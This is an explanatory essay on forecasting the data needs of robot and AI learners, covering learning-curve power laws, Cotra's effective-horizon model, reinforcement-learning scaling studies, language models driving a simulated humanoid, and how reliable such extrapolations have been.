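Under the law that Nie and colleagues propose, each new task takes less teaching than the last. The learning curves can also support a gloomier forecast. Data requirements rise steeply even on small tasks, such as moving around a grid or inserting a peg, so the much harder tasks that people would pay a machine to do should take more data to learn than anyone could collect.

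That conclusion needs more than those two observations. It also depends on five premises:

1. The curve keeps its shape beyond the largest dataset tested.
2. The learner stays the same, with the same network, inputs and training method.
3. It learns every task from scratch, so data collected for one task is no help with another.
4. Valuable tasks lie further along the same scale of difficulty as the small ones.
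5. People have to supply the data, one demonstration at a time.

Experiments have contradicted each of these at least once, and the resulting forecast of how many demonstrations are needed can be too low or too high. When the curves flattened in Ankile and colleagues' furniture experiments, extra data helped less than a power law would predict. A better network or broad pretraining usually makes the forecast too high.

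The hardest premise to defend is that tasks can be ranked on a single scale of difficulty. Even in BabyAI, levels that required more competencies were not always harder to learn. A household robot must handle many rooms and objects but rarely a clearance of a few millimetres, so the peg curve is a poor guide to how many demonstrations it needs. The amount of existing data matters too. Most people find drafting a contract harder than loading a dishwasher, but there are huge numbers of written contracts and few recordings of dishwasher loading that a robot could copy.

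### BabyAI's thousandfold gap

In 2018, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues concluded that learning methods would have to become at least a thousand times more efficient before a person could realistically do the teaching. Based on their figures, after a thousandfold improvement, learning to go to a red ball would take 50 to 62 demonstrations, about as many as Zhao and colleagues' operators recorded in an hour. Learning to find a named object in nine rooms would take 341 to 409.

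They were describing the methods of the time and calling for better ones. Li and colleagues' fine-tuned GPT-2 later needed at most a hundredth as many demonstrations on three levels, and a coding agent needed none.

The learner changed, so the 2018 numbers soon became a poor guide to how much data these levels need. But the growth from easy to hard levels did not shrink. PutNextLocal needed about 5 times as many demonstrations as GoToRedBall in 2018, and 20 times as many with GPT-2 at the dataset sizes Li and colleagues tried. The number of demonstrations needed can therefore keep rising steeply with difficulty even when it falls at every level to an amount people can collect.

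The measured gains came from a better input encoding and from pretraining on text, rather than from the networks of modules and subroutines that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues considered promising, although the programs the coding agent wrote are literally subroutines.

### Cotra's effective horizon

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, built a related idea into her 2020 report *Forecasting transformative AI with biological anchors*. Her model uses the human brain to estimate how many parameters a transformative AI system would need, and scaling laws to estimate how much computation it would take to train one. In simplified form,

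$$\text{training compute} \propto N \times D(N) \times h_{\text{eff}}$$

N is the number of parameters, and D(N) is the number of samples a model of that size needs when feedback is immediate. The last term, the effective horizon, covers both how long the learner must wait to find out whether an action was good and how rare and noisy the feedback is. If the effective horizon is a thousand times longer, training takes a thousand times as much data and compute.

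Cotra defined the effective horizon so that the data requirement grows in proportion to it. The linear growth is therefore true by definition, but the length of a real task's effective horizon is uncertain. In a 2022 update, she moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because she now thought it more plausible that training with short horizons would be enough.

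Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, measured the effect of delay separately. Their learner had to label handwritten digits and received a reward immediately after each correct answer. They then made the problem artificially harder by having the algorithm credit each reward to earlier actions as well, over a window of length h that they varied from 1 to 256. With a longer window, more irrelevant actions share the credit, which adds noise to the training signal. The learner can average out this noise with more samples, so theory predicts

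$$\text{samples needed} \approx A + B\,h$$

A is the number of samples needed for the task itself, and B is the number added by each unit of delay. The number of samples needed for 99% accuracy followed this formula closely, except at short horizons and for larger networks. At very short horizons, the number fell as h increased, which Hilton and colleagues suspect was due to poorly tuned training settings.

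The constant A determines how long the horizon must be before extending it greatly increases the data requirement. If A is 100,000 and B is 1,000, going from a horizon of 1 to 10 raises the requirement by only 9%, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it about ninefold. Hilton and colleagues don't know whether any realistic task is in the range where the delay dominates. The digits in their experiment appear in random order whatever the learner does, so it leaves out exploration, which can be the main difficulty in a long task.

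Their result also can't be applied directly to behavior cloning, where the learner never has to work out which action earned a reward. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, the number of demonstrations behavior cloning needs may not depend on the horizon.

### Whether harder tasks have flatter curves

In the peg experiments, a tighter clearance lowered the exponent, which is why the requirements grew so fast. Hilton and colleagues found that difficulty had no obvious effect on the exponents in three video games that each have an easy and a hard mode. In CoinRun, where the player has to reach a coin, the ratio of failures to successes fell with training compute at an exponent of 0.40 in easy mode and 0.48 in hard mode. These exponents describe compute in reinforcement learning, so they don't contradict the peg results, but they show that a harder version of a task doesn't always have a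 flatter curve.

The same study found that the constant multiplying the power law differs greatly between tasks. To use compute efficiently, a network of a given size had to train about 2,000 times longer on the battle game Dota 2 than on the digits. Hilton and colleagues suggest task horizon as a plausible cause. *Elastic Horizon* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, relies on their finding that a longer horizon changes this constant but not the exponent.

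Cotra's method is very sensitive to another exponent, which relates the best network size to the compute budget. Hilton and colleagues measured values between about 0.4 and 0.8. Training a network a thousand times larger takes about 5,600 times as much compute if the exponent is 0.8, a million times as much if it is 0.5, and about 32 million times as much if it is 0.4. Hilton and colleagues consider their measurements too uncertain to choose between these values, partly because they did not tune the learning rate separately for each budget.

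More recent work supports forecasting within a single game. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* accurately predicted the results of training runs with up to 100 times more compute in Craftax and in StarPilot, one of Hilton and colleagues' games. But in Craftax the best network size did not rise steadily with compute, and Cotra's method has to extend the relationship between the two over many orders of magnitude.

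### Broad pretraining and the humanoid trial

The main reply to the pessimistic forecast is that many tasks can share the same pretraining data, and each then needs only a few examples of its own. Robot control is a good test for general-purpose language models, because most of their training data has nothing to do with moving a robot's joints.

In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. For each of ten tasks, a model received a goal and five practice episodes, and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

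The new data for each task was therefore five attempts by the model itself, with no expert demonstrations. That was enough for Astra to succeed every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. These three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine. The average of 61% therefore doesn't show that five attempts are nearly enough for every task.

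Other data may have gone into the system before the practice began. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, yet a few months earlier *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) had found that no model could make the same type of robot stand up from the floor, and that models could not control humanoids without a pretrained policy for the joints. This suggests that a ready-made controller may have handled the balancing. If so, the total should include the data used to train that controller.

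The language models may also have trained on robot tasks. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), by the robot-model evaluation company Playground, compares robot control with coding skill. GPT-6.2 Astra's robot rating is 382 points higher than its coding scores predict, so its odds of beating a rival are about nine times the expected odds. Playground believes AI companies now fine-tune their models for robots, but public results can't confirm this.

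Human design work is another hidden input. According to The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human-designed building blocks*, language models had trouble writing robot programs unless people gave them suitable functions to build on. A system that generated several candidate programs and combined them did better, matching or beating human-written code on four of seven tasks while using only low-level functions.

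The way a model connects to the robot also changes how capable it looks. When models moved a robot arm directly in Berman and colleagues' tests, they completed between 0% and 5.5% of kitchen tasks. They did far better when they supervised a policy pretrained on robot data, although the policy usually did even better alone. The strongest models did help on tasks that the policy could not do by itself.

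Reports differ on whether general models now beat specialised ones. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which GPT-6 Astra beat the best specialised policies at handling objects. In *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn describes a simulated contest in which Astra and three other general models beat specialised policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than a specialised policy on physical tasks such as opening doors and pouring.

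Precision still seems difficult for general models too. In a test reported by Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026), Astra put a block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its groove in only 2 of 20. Ordinary software calculated the joint angles for both tasks. The gap is too large to be chance, but it comes from a single informal test. Playground reports rapid progress on precision tasks since then.

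The evidence shows that not every new robot task needs its own large set of demonstrations. The total amount of data may still be large, but nobody outside the companies knows how much robot data the models trained on. Some of the time and money also shifts from teaching the robot to running it. On the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, Playground estimates that the best language model succeeds one time in ten, and that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115 in model usage.

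### Comparing people and machines

People seem to learn from far fewer examples than machines do, but the size of the gap depends on whether we count earlier experience. Hilton and colleagues compared the two on StarPilot, a game in which the player shoots enemies and dodges their fire. A person can reach a score of about 20 after a few attempts when the game is slowed to three frames per second. They extrapolated their curves to an infinitely wide network and estimated that a machine would need 18 million steps to do the same, around 10,000 times as many as a person.

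At three frames per second, 18 million steps last about 1,700 hours, so the person's share is about ten minutes. But the network starts unable to see, while the person has used their eyes since birth. The table adds that earlier experience, assuming a 20-year-old who has been awake 16 hours a day.

| What counts | Person | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Practice at the game | About 10 minutes | About 1,700 hours |
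| Practice plus all earlier experience | About 117,000 hours | About 1,700 hours |

By the first count the network needs 10,000 times as much experience as the person, and by the second the person needs about 70 times as much as the network. The second count is no fairer as a measure of efficiency, because the person can use those 20 years for many other tasks. It also leaves out whatever abilities people inherit through evolution, which nobody knows how to convert into hours.

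For Dota 2, Hilton and colleagues crudely estimated that the network needs 100 to 1,000 times as much play as a person. They consider this comparison somewhat fairer because the network receives the state of the game as structured data and doesn't have to learn to interpret images. They expect a smaller gap for pretrained models.

A consistent comparison between an adult and a pretrained model would count either only new practice for both or all experience for both. If only new practice counts, Astra's five attempts at the toy piano are in the human range, but its failures with laundry are not, since most adults can load a washing machine without practice. If all experience counts, the largest robot models no longer seem short of data. The 270,000 hours of manipulation data behind Generalist AI's GEN-0 would fill about 46 years of waking life.

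### How accurate data forecasts have been

Even with a fixed learner and a single task, a forecast from small datasets can be far off. Jain, Swaminathan and colleagues studied this problem in image recognition in *A Meta-Learning Approach to Predicting Performance and Data Requirements*, often starting from five or fewer images per category. On logarithmic axes, the error typically falls along a curve at first and along a straight line later, so a power law fitted to the early part has the wrong slope for the rest.

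A change in the power law's exponent can greatly alter a forecast of how much data is needed. Suppose a classifier is wrong 50% of the time and the target is 10%. If the early results suggest an exponent of 0.2, the forecast is 3,125 times as much data. If the exponent is actually 0.5 from that point on, 25 times as much is enough.

Jain and colleagues' solution is a piecewise power law:

$$\log(\text{error}) = \begin{cases} \theta_1 + \theta_2 \log n + \theta_3 (\log n)^2 & \text{if } n \le N \\ \theta_4 + \theta_5 \log n & \text{if } n > N \end{cases}$$

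Here n is the number of examples and N is the point where the curve becomes a straight line. The two parts must join smoothly, so only four of the six constants are free. Small datasets contain little information about N, so a separate model predicts it from patterns in the learning curves of other datasets.

In one example, the plain power law overestimated the data requirement 12-fold, and the piecewise law overestimated it 1.9-fold. Jain and colleagues then reduced the error to 1.2-fold by collecting data in two rounds. They stopped the first round where the forecast became too uncertain, then retrained the classifier and fitted the curve again, so the last improvement came from a new measurement as well as a better formula.

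That example is more favorable than the average. Across 16 image classification datasets, the piecewise law reduced the average error in predicted accuracy from 9.2 to 5.8 percentage points, but it was less accurate than the plain law on four of them. Its predictions were off by 17 points on photographs of cars and 19 points on one set of aircraft photographs. Nobody has tested it on behavior cloning, where success rates are noisier and a policy's own mistakes change the observations it receives.

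Other forecasts have had mixed results:

| Forecast | Distance beyond the fitted data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| NetHack, Tuyls and colleagues | 1.5 to 7 times the compute | Loss almost exact, scores somewhat higher than predicted |
| StarPilot and Craftax, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* | Up to 100 times the compute | Accurate |
| Driving, Naumann and colleagues | 4 times the data | Predicted 4,793 hours, needed 8,192 |
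| Desktop tasks, a line through *OpenCUA*'s two results | About 37,000 times the data | A different model and training method reached the score first |

### When to trust an extrapolation

The two game studies predicted the results of much larger runs well, while the driving forecast extrapolated less far and was wrong by a factor of 1.7. Distance alone therefore does not explain how accurate the forecasts were. The game studies also used simulators that could supply almost unlimited data, and they kept the learner and the performance measure consistent.

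A direct way to test a curve is to fit it to all but the largest dataset, then predict the result for that one. If that dataset is four times the size of the next largest, an accurate prediction supports extrapolating by roughly another factor of four. It is weak evidence for extrapolating by a factor of a thousand, because a plateau could begin anywhere in between. The test should use the outcome that matters in practice, such as the distance a car drives between failures, rather than the error in its predicted path.

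Fitting more than one plausible formula shows how much of an estimate comes from the data rather than the choice of formula. The competing AndroidControl estimates are too far apart to set a data-collection budget, and the forecast of 1,191 environment-object pairs has the same weakness. When the formulas give different estimates, it is safer to collect a few times more data, measure again and refit than to commit to the full estimated amount.

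Forecasting for a harder task requires a second extrapolation, from one level of difficulty to another, usually from fewer data points. Xu and colleagues had five peg clearances, and BabyAI's sequence of levels has only four points. Such a forecast is most credible when the harder task differs in only one measured property and is close to the range already tested.

Changing the learner may shift the curve, steepen it or raise its ceiling, so it requires new measurements. Until someone makes them, a very large forecast, such as 25 million demonstrations for a peg with 4 mm of clearance, is best read as a warning about the current method.
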